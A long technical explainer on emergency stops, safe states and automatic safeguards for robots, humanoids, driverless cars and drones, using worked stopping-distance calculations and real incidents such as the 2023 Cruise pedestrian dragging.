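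The phone may also have lost its connection to the robot, and a busy network can delay the command. *When Discovery Becomes a Storm* (2026) examines robots that run ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Their programs send background messages to find one another, and on a shared wireless network these messages compete for transmission time. This traffic may delay a stop command sent over the same Wi-Fi.

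An app could send regular "all is well" messages, as a radio remote does, but phones often pause apps that are not on the screen. The robot would then stop whenever its operator took a call. Leaving out the watchdog, which stops the robot when the messages cease, prevents these stops, but people may not notice a lost connection until they need to stop the robot. An app is useful as an additional way to stop a robot, but a venue should not accept it as the only one.

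### A control centre on a mobile network

A supervisor in a control centre needs the network both to receive the camera picture and to send the command. In early 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long these transmissions take, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists their answers. May Mobility reported an average one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, Nuro reported 200, and Waymo reported 150 for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. At Motional, the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and the reply takes 80. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

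At 48 km/h, a car travels about 4 m during Waymo's domestic round-trip delay and 6.7 m during the overseas one. Zoox and May Mobility gave longer worst-case delays of 333 and 500 milliseconds. With a delay of half a second each way, the car travels more than 13 m. These distances are much shorter than the 76 m it might cover while a supervisor answers the call and works out what is happening.

A complete loss of contact is more serious. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars go to a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. This works like a watchdog, but each company sets its own time limit. A radio remote can use a timeout of a fraction of a second because its operator is nearby. A car that stopped that quickly whenever the mobile signal faltered would block tunnels and junctions, so its timeout has to be longer,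 and a supervisor's stop command may arrive many seconds late or never.

A command may arrive and still have no effect. Remote assistants generally send advice, and Waymo told Markey that its driving software can reject their suggestions. Zoox said that its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. Rejecting advice in this way is sensible because the car has a more current view of the road. However, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

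It is dangerous for the driving software to reject an order to stop, so a control centre needs a stop command that is separate from the advice it sends. The software may choose how hard to brake and, if there is time, where to halt, but it should not decide whether to stop.

### Keeping the stop out of the software's reach

On many robots, the program that causes a dangerous movement also receives the command to stop it. If that program hangs, or if its designers didn't make it possible to interrupt a dance, the command fails. The company that rented out the robot in Linyi described such a limit.

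An emergency stop should act on the motors' power or brakes through its own channel. The main software may detect that someone has pressed stop, so that it does not keep trying to move the robot, but it should not be able to block, delay or reset the stop. This is especially important for robots controlled by an AI model, because nobody can test the model in every situation, and an update may change how it responds to a command it used to obey. If the stop bypasses the model, the stop's safety does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

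The winning robot in a 2022 competition for remotely operated machines shows one way to divide these powers. According to *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023), a program could restart the robot's arms after an automatic safety stop, but only if nobody had triggered the manual emergency stop. Because a frozen program cannot detect that it has frozen, a separate watchdog device restarted the main computer if it hung, which happened once in testing. Restarting the computer does not necessarily stop the machine, since the motor controllers may keep following their last command, as in New York.

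Shared parts can undo this independence. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory cell the team built, in which a certified safety controller sends stop commands to a humanoid by radio. The robot also stands still if communication fails. The commands go to an onboard computer that is not safety-rated and also runs the balancing software. If that computer crashed, the robot could lose both its ability to respond to the stop command and its balance. The designers could not simply bypass the computer, because the robot needs the balancing software to stop without falling.

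A shared part can make two stop channels much more likely to fail together. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 uses. If the channels are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If 10% of the failures have a common cause that disables both, such as an overheated circuit board, the combined rate rises to about one in 10,000. Ding and colleagues cite the same 10% as a cautious assumption in a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop.

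The stop receiver and the motors can share a power supply if losing power stops the machine safely, as it does on a wheeled robot whose brakes are closed by springs, but sharing is dangerous if the brakes need electricity to close. A brief dip in voltage, such as when several motors start at once, can also restart the receiver. The motors must then stay off until the receiver is working again, or nobody will be able to stop the robot for a few seconds.

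For a machine that should brake gently, designers can back up the braking software with an independent timer. The stop command starts both the software's braking routine and the timer, which cuts the power when it runs out, whether or not the software has worked. The pavement robot needs 0.75 seconds to brake, so a one-second timer would leave a margin of 0.25 seconds. If the software failed to respond, the robot would travel 1.5 m before the timer cut the power, and would then need more distance to halt without power.

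### Forged and blocked signals

An attacker can also interfere with a wireless stop. Trend Micro (2019), a security company, studied equipment from seven manufacturers and found that attackers could exploit weaknesses in radio remotes to take control of cranes, drills and mining machines, or make the machines appear to malfunction. The attacks in its report, *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, include abuse of the emergency stop.

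Blocking the radio signal of a machine with a watchdog can only make it stop, which is a nuisance and may be dangerous on a road. A forged "all is well" message is worse, because it could keep the machine running after the operator has pressed stop. A checksum detects accidental damage but not forgery, since a forger can calculate a correct one. The message needs a cryptographic code that only the paired remote can produce, and a counter that lets the machine reject recordings of old messages.

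The draft of IEC 62745 requires a key switch, an access code or a similar barrier against unauthorised use of a wireless control. This seems to conflict with letting anyone stop a machine in public, because a bystander would not have the key or code. Adding a physical button to the machine mostly resolves the conflict. The button needs no code because whoever presses it must be next to the machine and can stop only that one. It would also fit the draft's note that an emergency stop on a wireless control must not be a machine's only one.

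Stricter checks make sense for commands that work from a distance, especially if they reach many machines. A forged command that halted a whole fleet of driverless cars could block a city's ambulances. But the checks should not slow down the person at the control. An attendant can pair a remote with the robot at the start of a shift. The stop button then works without a login, and the robot verifies each message in milliseconds. If verification fails because of an expired key or a wrong clock, the robot should treat the message as missing and let its watchdog stop it.

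The reset can require a key or a code even when the stop does not, because anyone may need to stop a robot, but only someone who has checked that nobody is underneath it should be able to restart it.

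## What state the machine is in once it has stopped

After an emergency stop, a machine may wait minutes or hours for someone authorized to reset it. It has to remain harmless throughout, which for some machines is harder than stopping.

A small wheeled robot on level ground is brought to rest by friction once its motors are off, and it then has no energy left that could hurt anyone. It stays safe even if its battery goes flat or its computer crashes. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, meaning that it is safe without power.

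Whether a stopped machine is safe depends as much on where it is as on how it is built. Some machines can still roll, topple or fall out of the air after their motors stop, and one that stops in a traffic lane obstructs moving vehicles. Some machines therefore need an active safe state, which lasts only while their power and control keep working.

| Machine | Safe state | What must keep working to hold it | If the power fails |
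|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot on level ground | Standing still | Nothing | It stays where it is |
| Wheeled robot on a slope | Standing with its brakes closed | Brakes that close without power | It rolls away if it has no such brakes |
| Four-legged robot | Lying on a level floor | Nothing | It sinks down, and on a slope it may slide |
| Humanoid | Standing in balance, or sitting | For standing: battery, motors, sensors and balancing software | It falls if it was standing |
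| Driverless car | Parked out of traffic | The parking brake | It may be stuck in a traffic lane |
| Drone | On the ground with its rotors still | Nothing | It falls if it was in the air |

### Slopes

A pavement ramp with a gradient of 8% is enough to set a robot rolling if its wheels turn freely. Gravity alone would accelerate it at 0.78 m/s², and rolling resistance might reduce that by 0.15 m/s². After 2 m it is moving at about 1.6 m/s, slightly faster than the normal driving speed of the pavement robot in the earlier calculations.

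Brakes held open by electricity and closed by springs prevent this, because they engage when power is lost. But locked wheels make it harder to push a robot off a crossing, so such brakes need a release that people can work by hand. On the 8% ramp, a person can hold back a 40 kg robot with about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag. A 400 kg cleaning machine needs ten times that force, and a passer-by who released its brakes could easily lose control of it.

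A legged robot can still move after an emergency stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for the company's four-legged robot RBQ, describes two stop controls that leave the robot in different states. A button on the robot's rear puts all the joints into heavy damping, so the legs resist movement but no longer follow commands, and the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors. The legs do not lock afterwards, so the robot can keep sliding or rolling on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor.

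The manual tells users to check the floor and the robot's posture, and approach only from a safe direction. That is reasonable advice for a trained operator, but a passer-by who sees the robot go limp will probably assume the danger is over.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A two-legged robot has most of its mass high above a small base, and its motors constantly adjust to keep it upright. If the motors lose power, the robot falls. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 m releases about 200 joules, more than the kinetic energy of a delivery robot moving at nearly 10 km/h. It can hit anyone whose distance from it is less than about its own height.

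In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics warns that a category 0 stop can make a walking humanoid more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. His company sells safety technology for robots and would profit from a change of stopping method, but his warning is physically sound, because a category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators and a walking humanoid can fall without it.

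Cutting the power can still be right as a last resort. A robot that keeps flailing after a controlled stop fails may injure several people, which can be worse than a single fall. The backup timer described earlier for wheeled machines, which cuts the power when the braking software fails, would make a humanoid fall. The humanoid's designer therefore has to decide in advance whether falling or continuing to move is more dangerous. The answer may depend on whether the robot is alone on a stage or has children close to it.

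### The Siemens humanoid cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. The usual methods for rating a stop assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop they use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, and engineers can calculate how often such switches fail. In a humanoid, a radio command and the balancing software replace the switches, and nobody has established comparable failure figures for that software.

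In the team's factory cell, the gap begins where the stop command leaves the controller, because every part before that point is a certified safety component. A Unitree G1 humanoid walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The workspace measures 3 m by 1.5 m, and the conveyor closes off most of its edge. A light curtain, a set of light beams that detects anyone passing through, guards the open side. Breaking a beam or pressing the emergency stop brings the robot to a balanced standstill, which lasts until an operator acknowledges the stop.

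The team tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a better fit, because the power stays on while the robot stands.

| Stage of the stop | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio command reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms |
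| Robot's computer processes the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds. The mechanical stop accounts for almost nine-tenths of this, so a faster radio link would barely shorten it. This total holds only if the command arrives within the usual 39 milliseconds. If the link fails and the watchdog triggers the stop, its 192-millisecond limit replaces the usual delay and the total rises to about 1.27 seconds.

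At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s used in ISO 13855, a person covers about 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2.0 m in the longer one. The light curtain must be at least that far from the hazard, plus allowances for reaching through the beams and for the robot's own movement. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could add another 0.6 m. Even without these allowances, the distance is greater than the short side of the cell.

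The team also deliberately interrupted communication by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller. It tried each method three times. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

This is encouraging, but twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The watchdog limit, the robot's processing and the mechanical stop add up to 1.2 seconds, but the slowest trial took slightly longer, so the mechanical stop may sometimes take more than one second. None of the four methods shut down the robot's own computer, which keeps it upright.

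A stop is harder in mid-step. With both feet on the floor, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it would topple if it froze, so it has to finish the step first. The foot must land near the capture point, the place where the robot can come to rest above it. In the simplest model of walking, this point lies ahead of the centre of mass by

x = v√(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, the foot has to land about 27 cm ahead. If a kerb, a bag or a child is in that place, the robot may have no good step to take.

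Stopping too abruptly can topple the robot, so braking harder is not always safer. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers must base the separation distance on the robot's slowest stop in mid-step. They have not yet published a curve of stopping distance against speed, which a venue would need to decide how far back to keep visitors.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

An emergency stop can come at any moment, including one from which the robot cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, developed software that estimates, throughout a task, whether a stop would succeed if it started now. They define the value of a state x, meaning the robot's current posture and motion, as

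V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches a stable standing posture within a set time, without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit on the way

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a confidence level that the designer chooses. The stoppable states together form the safe-stoppable envelope. The envelope depends on the program that carries out the stop, so a better program makes it larger.

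Testing thousands of stops on a real humanoid would wreck it, so the researchers ran the tests in a simulator. They recorded a Unitree G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They then loaded the recorded states into the simulator, started the stop program from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They used the results to train a neural network, the monitor, to predict whether a stop would succeed. They needed over 40% less data for similar accuracy when they sampled most densely where the monitor had made its worst errors.

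A stop led to a fall or a collision from about 29% of the states sampled evenly from simulated runs of the task. In a typical failure, the robot's legs stood still but its arms hit something on their way to the resting posture. This happened mostly during picking up and putting down. The stop program moved the arms without taking account of what was around them. Among spectators, the arms could hit a person in the same way, even if somebody had triggered the stop to protect that person.

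The monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones on five real runs it had not seen before. If 35% of states are unsafe, as in the training data from the real robot, the monitor would miss about 21 unsafe states and raise about 195 false alarms in every 1,000 states. The designer can trade missed unsafe states against false alarms by changing the threshold. In simulation, the most cautious setting caught 99.4% of unsafe states but recognised only 62% of safe ones.

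The floor affects the result too. Raising the friction in the simulator cut the share of unsafe states that the monitor caught from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tipped over them. A show that moves from polished stone to rubber matting might need a new test.

The monitor is most useful before anyone presses the button. If the robot slows or changes its posture whenever it nears the edge of the envelope, a later stop is more likely to succeed. Using the monitor to hold back a stop that somebody has already requested would be much more questionable, because that person may have seen a danger the robot's sensors missed.

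Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability, because it caught more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. That claim goes too far, because a success rate in simulation is weak evidence of how often the hardware and software fail in use. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, argue more cautiously that it can reduce the risk but cannot by itself support certification.

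### A humanoid that sits down

A humanoid that stays standing until someone resets it may run out of battery and fall, even if its balancing software works perfectly. If it sits or kneels instead, it has a lower center of gravity and a wider base, so losing power has much less effect.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's humanoid, Digit, reached its present design. The third generation initially had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. The next version had the safety controller on board and a category 1 stop that worked even when the connection was lost. Such a stop ends by cutting power, so a two-legged robot must by then be in a posture it can hold without its motors.

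Agility announced Digit 5, the fifth generation of its robot, in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it continuously watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. By lowering itself, the robot moves from an active safe state to a nearly fail-passive one while the person is still some distance away.

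The movement itself needs power, a few moments and clear floor space. It is less suitable when someone is within reach of the robot's knees or arms, or when the robot is holding a heavy load. The video shows how the design should work but not how often it fails.

Agility built Digit 5 to share a workplace with employees at a safe distance. The company says robots serving the public will need far more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence. The Digits it has already deployed work behind physical barriers. Many of the humanoids performing in Chinese shopping centres and museums had no such barriers.

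### Cars and the minimal risk condition

A parked car stays still without power, so in that respect it is fail-passive. The danger comes from the traffic around it, and the safest place to stop may be some distance away. When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it is therefore supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk. A car that has stopped in the middle of a motorway may meet the definition, although it would be much safer on the hard shoulder.

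A car needs more of its systems working to reach a better stopping place. Cruise's driverless taxis were meant to stop differently depending on the fault, according to the investigation report the company made public (Cruise, 2024). A car that had a serious fault but could still drive was to pull over at the side of the road. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it was to slow down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. After a total loss of that system, it was to brake quickly in its own lane.

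This order makes sense when the only problem is a fault in the car, but after a collision, driving to the roadside can be the most dangerous thing the car does.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red pedestrian signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her in front of an empty, driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed for the Cruise investigation, and Koopman combined its findings with the rest of the report.

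| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is about 6.5 m short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
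| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 s | The software detects an inconsistency in the wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to its final stop |

The taxi dragged her for about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Two errors led to this. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It therefore ordered the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have ordered an emergency stop and kept the taxi where it was.

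The taxi was already in that lane, but its software's map had the lane's edge wrong, so the taxi drove on to find a better place to stop. It had stopped successfully, and then a function meant to make the stop safer caused further harm. Exponent found no broken sensor, brake or computer.

The remote staff could not have prevented the movement, because it began a twentieth of a second after the taxi had stopped. When they connected, the taxi was already pulling over. It might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) if the woman's body had not disturbed the wheels. Even then the taxi took three seconds to halt, although hard braking from its highest speed during the manoeuvre would have stopped it in about half a second.

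Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. The company estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The San Francisco accident happened after little more than 5 million miles, so the true interval may be shorter.

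Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its stranded cars had been criticised so much. Blocking a lane does cause harm, but a minute's delay to traffic is trivial compared with driving over someone twice. The woman was still under the taxi when emergency crews arrived, and they asked the remote staff to keep it where it was while they freed her.

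The same rule would suit smaller machines, such as the Avride delivery robot that kept turning after it bumped into a woman in Philadelphia.

### Robotaxis stranded in traffic

Even if every car follows its rules correctly, a hundred of them stopping in traffic lanes at once can block a city, whereas a single stopped car is only a nuisance.

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. All were from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu. According to the city's traffic police, reports of stationary cars began to arrive at 8:57 pm (cited in Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear more than a week later.

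The stopped car was not safe for those passengers, even if it was safe for pedestrians. A driverless taxi should have doors that people can open without power or a network connection. It should also tell them whether it is safer to leave or stay, which is difficult if the fault has also cut off the supervisor.

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have become stranded in several ways. During the power cut of December 2025, some waited in traffic for answers from overloaded remote staff. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars ran out of battery on 4 July 2026 in the gridlock around the holiday fireworks. Waymo said that severe congestion and unplanned road closures had trapped the cars (箫雨, *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*). Nobody was hurt, and some cars drove away when the traffic eased, but those that had drained their batteries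 while idling needed a tow.

A fail-passive car with a flat battery remains stable, but it cannot move out of the way of an ambulance. Operators can reduce this risk by sending cars out of crowded areas early and reserving enough charge for a last trip to the roadside.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes another kind of stranding, caused by a storm in November 2026. Several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company temporarily suspended its San Francisco service. A single car is right to refuse to drive into deep water, but it is a mistake to let more cars follow it into the same street.

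Recovery is slow because the cars all need help at the same time. If ten crews need 15 minutes for each car, the last of 100 cars is cleared after two and a half hours. A company that tests only whether one car can reach a minimal risk condition will miss this problem. It also has to test where its cars would stand if they all stopped at once, and how quickly it could clear the roads that ambulances use.

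### Drones in the air

A multirotor drone stays in the air only while its motors are running. If a 2 kg drone loses power at a height of 30 m, it falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at up to 24 m/s (87 km/h), with almost 600 joules of energy. If it was flying forward at 10 m/s, it lands up to 25 m further on, possibly among people who had not noticed it. Air resistance reduces the impact speed, energy and distance somewhat.

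A pilot or an automatic system can choose between four responses, each of which needs different parts of the drone to work.

| Response | What must keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors, battery, balance control and a way to measure position | The battery runs out, or the drone drifts |
| Land at once | The same, plus a way to judge height and a clear landing place | People, traffic or water below |
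| Return to the start | The same, plus navigation and enough charge for the trip | Obstacles and headwind on the way |
| Cut the power | A cut-off that still works when the autopilot has failed | The drone falls on someone |

Hovering is a drone's closest equivalent to an ordinary stop. It ends the drone's movement towards a person and gives the pilot time to decide, but it is an active safe state that lasts only until the battery is empty, when the drone falls. A hovering drone that loses its position signal may also drift with the wind, even if its balance control is working normally.

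Drones commonly return to their starting point when they lose their radio link. This works well over open land but badly when the route back crosses a crowd or the wind has changed. A drone that flies at 12 m/s covers 1 km in 83 seconds on a calm day. Against a wind of 8 m/s it needs 250 seconds and may run out of charge on the way. It should therefore recalculate throughout the flight whether it can still get back, and land early if the margin becomes too small.

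Landing at once uses the least energy of the controlled responses that end on the ground. But the drone needs a suitable place to land beneath it, and there may be none over a street festival. A planner can choose emergency landing sites along the route before take-off, so that a failing drone only has to reach the nearest one. The landing is not complete until the rotors stop, because people tend to walk up to a drone that has just come down.

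Flight termination means deliberately ending a drone's flight by cutting its power. It makes sense when nobody can control the drone any longer and it is heading to where a crash would do more harm, such as from an empty field towards a full stadium. Because the autopilot may have failed, the cut-off needs its own receiver and power supply.

A parachute makes termination much less dangerous. If it slows the 2 kg drone to 5 m/s, the drone lands with 25 joules instead of almost 600. But the parachute needs some height to open, and the drone then drifts. Descending from 30 m at that speed takes six seconds, and a 6 m/s wind carries the drone 36 m sideways in that time. The clear area below therefore has to be larger than for a straight fall.

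Cutting a drone's power becomes the best choice when it is close to the ground. A 2 kg drone that drops from 1 m lands with about 20 joules of energy, while its spinning rotors can cut anyone who touches them. If a drone is tangled in someone's hair or clothing at head height, hovering and returning are both dangerous, and its motors should stop immediately.

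## Automatic safeguards that act faster than a person

Nobody can press a button in time to interrupt a half-second kick or stop a car when a child runs out just in front of it. Other measures have to reduce the risk in those cases. A speed limit or a fence works all the time, without detecting anybody. Scanners, bumpers and automatic brakes react within a few tenths of a second, but only if a sensor detects the person.

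The response times in the table are rough values for the delay before the machine begins to react. Braking takes further time.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Action | Typical response time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, mass and force | None | Makes a collision milder | Always in force | Small children, people trapped against a wall |
| Barrier or keep-out area | None for a fence, the machine's position for an electronic boundary | Keeps people and machine apart | Always in force, or 0.1–1 s | People who climb over, position errors |
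| Safety-rated scanner | Something enters the protective field | Protective stop | 0.1–0.3 s | Glass, thin shiny objects, anything above or below the beam |
| Slowing near people | A person comes closer | Lower speed | 0.1–0.3 s | The same, and people who run |
| Contact detection | Pressure on a bumper or an unexpected load on a motor | Stop or retreat | 0.01–0.1 s | The first blow, light touches |
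| Automatic emergency braking | A predicted collision | Hard braking | A few tenths of a second | Dark or reflective clothing, people hidden behind vehicles |
| Independent monitor | A command that breaks a safety rule | A safe command instead | 0.001–0.1 s | Dangers outside its rules, faulty sensor data |

### Limits on speed, mass and force

A speed limit helps even when every sensor fails, and a small reduction can decide whether a machine hits someone. In one example, a driverless Waymo car braked from 17 mph to just under 6 mph before hitting a child. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the child was nine and was crossing between junctions in a school zone in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the child had come out from behind an SUV and that a human driver could not have braked as quickly (Cota-Robles, 2026, *Child struck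 by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*).

That may be true, but it takes the car's speed before braking for granted. With the same braking from the same point, a car travelling at about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)) would have stopped before it reached the child. There were good reasons to drive more slowly. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

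Some machines have to touch people or may do so by accident, and for them engineers turn a limit on force into a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the method, which treats the part of the body as a spring. The collision must not compress the spring beyond the permitted force, which gives

v_max = F_max/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_person

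F_max is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the spring and μ the combined effective mass. Suppose a 40 kg delivery robot runs into the shin of a 75 kg adult, the permitted force is 260 newtons, and the shin compresses by 1 mm for every 60 newtons. The robot may then move at no more than 0.21 m/s, about a seventh of the pavement robot's speed in the earlier calculations. For a robot as heavy as the K5, the limit falls only to 0.15 m/s.

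Padding makes a bigger difference than mass. If a soft bumper makes the contact yield by 1 mm for every 5 newtons, the 40 kg robot may touch the shin at up to 0.72 m/s, though the bumper must then compress by 5 cm. Children need lower limits than adults, especially where the robot is as high as the child's head. The formula covers only the impact, so motors that keep pushing afterwards need a separate force limit.

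### Barriers and keep-out areas

A fence around a performing humanoid has to be out of the robot's reach and hard to climb, since children in Linyi got past a warning line. An electronic boundary restrains the machine instead of the people, and it has to allow for stopping distance and position errors. If the pavement robot needs 0.9 m to stop and may be 0.5 m from where its computer places it, the stop has to begin 1.4 m before the real edge. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, so a robot there needs another way to locate itself.

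### Scanners that trigger a protective stop

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the machine, usually at shin height, and measures distances from the returning light. The machine stops when something enters the protective field, a nearby area whose size the designer sets. The scanner is called "safety-rated" because it also stops the machine when it detects a fault in itself.

*GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser light may pass through glass, bounce off at an angle or return too weakly. A scanner may then miss a glass door or mistake a reflection for an obstacle. Black cloth also reflects little light, so a standard for safety scanners requires tests with a material that reflects only 1.8%, much like black corduroy. Ordinary depth cameras don't have to pass those tests.

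*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of robots in German public places between 2023 and 2025, with safety experts present. A sweeping robot for a station underpass in Ulm had a certified scanner and stopped in time for a black test cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. A litter-collecting robot for parks had a depth camera and a bumper, but only the bumper counted as a safety device.

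The team made new test objects for the park robot because existing ones mostly represent adults. Two had the dimensions of a five-year-old, one standing and one squatting. The others were a hiking pole and a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick that represented the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg. The team reported passes and failures instead of detection rates, so the tests show what can go wrong but not how often. None of the objects represented a child lying on the ground, who could be partly below a scanner's beam.

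Designers can add a margin to a machine's stopping distance to allow for inaccurate sensor readings. The household robot in *AnyUser* (2026) moves at 0.3 m/s and needs about 0.1 m to react and brake. Its designers add another 0.1 m for bad readings around shiny or dark surfaces. This margin helps when the sensor slightly overestimates a person's distance, but not when it fails to detect the person.

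### Slowing down as people come closer

A robot that drives at full speed until somebody enters its protective field needs a large field. With speed and separation monitoring, it slows down as the distance shrinks, so that it can always stop before contact. The earlier formula for a machine's highest speed, extended to include the person's approach, gives the limit at distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + a²t² + 2a(S − C)) − at − v_h

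where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and C an allowance for measurement errors. The table applies this to the pavement robot, with the same braking and 0.2-second delay as before and C = 0.1 m. Its full speed is 1.5 m/s.

| Distance | Person standing still | Person walking towards it (1.6 m/s) | Child running towards it (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | Full speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
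| 1.5 m | Full speed | 0.9 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1 m | Full speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s | Standstill |

A person standing still may start walking at any moment, so the middle column is the safer choice for adults. Under it, the robot stops at about 0.4 m. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule for factory robots, in which the speed falls in a straight line from the outer edge of a warning field to the edge of the protective field. For the pavement robot, a line from full speed at 2.5 m to zero at 0.42 m stays just within the limits for a walking adult. Safety assessors also find a straight line easy to understand.

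Separation monitoring suits a robot that never has to touch anything. Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics pointed out that a humanoid's main purpose is to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). A humanoid that hands someone a bag cannot keep a fixed distance from that person, so it needs force limits on the arm that makes contact and separation monitoring for the rest of its body.

### Contact detection

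A bumper closes a switch when something presses on it. A robot arm can detect contact without a bumper by comparing the load on its joints with the load its planned movement should produce. Both methods work in darkness and in front of glass, but only after the machine has touched something. Joint measurements can also miss a light touch or a push in a direction that barely loads the joints.

A bumper has to give way at least as far as the robot travels after the first touch. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and the pavement robot's brakes, that distance is about 5 cm at 0.3 m/s but 71 cm at 1.5 m/s. Bumpers therefore protect people well only on slow machines.

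Memmesheimer and colleagues measured the park robot's impact force by driving it into force sensors at 0.3 m/s, its target speed when working autonomously. Under remote control, the robot drove faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, so a speed limit should apply in both modes.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars travel too fast for contact bumpers to stop them in time, so their braking systems have to predict collisions. The system detects an obstacle, estimates the time to collision and brakes hard when that time becomes short. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the car must start braking when the time to collision is at least v/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 7 m/s², that is 0.8 seconds from 40 km/h and 1.6 seconds from 80 km/h. A system that waited until 1 second was left would stop the car in time from 40 km/h, but from 80 km/h the car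 would hit the obstacle at almost 50 km/h. Manufacturers accept some delay because braking earlier causes more false alarms and the driver may still steer around the obstacle.

*Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in March 2026 of two recent cars on a Dutch track, with a dummy car standing in the lane. A safety driver swerved at the last safe moment if the car had not braked. In the standard tests, emergency braking succeeded every time below 40 km/h and less reliably at higher speeds. The driver had to step in during 4 of 20 runs at speeds up to 70 km/h, but there were too few runs to establish how much speed affects braking reliability.

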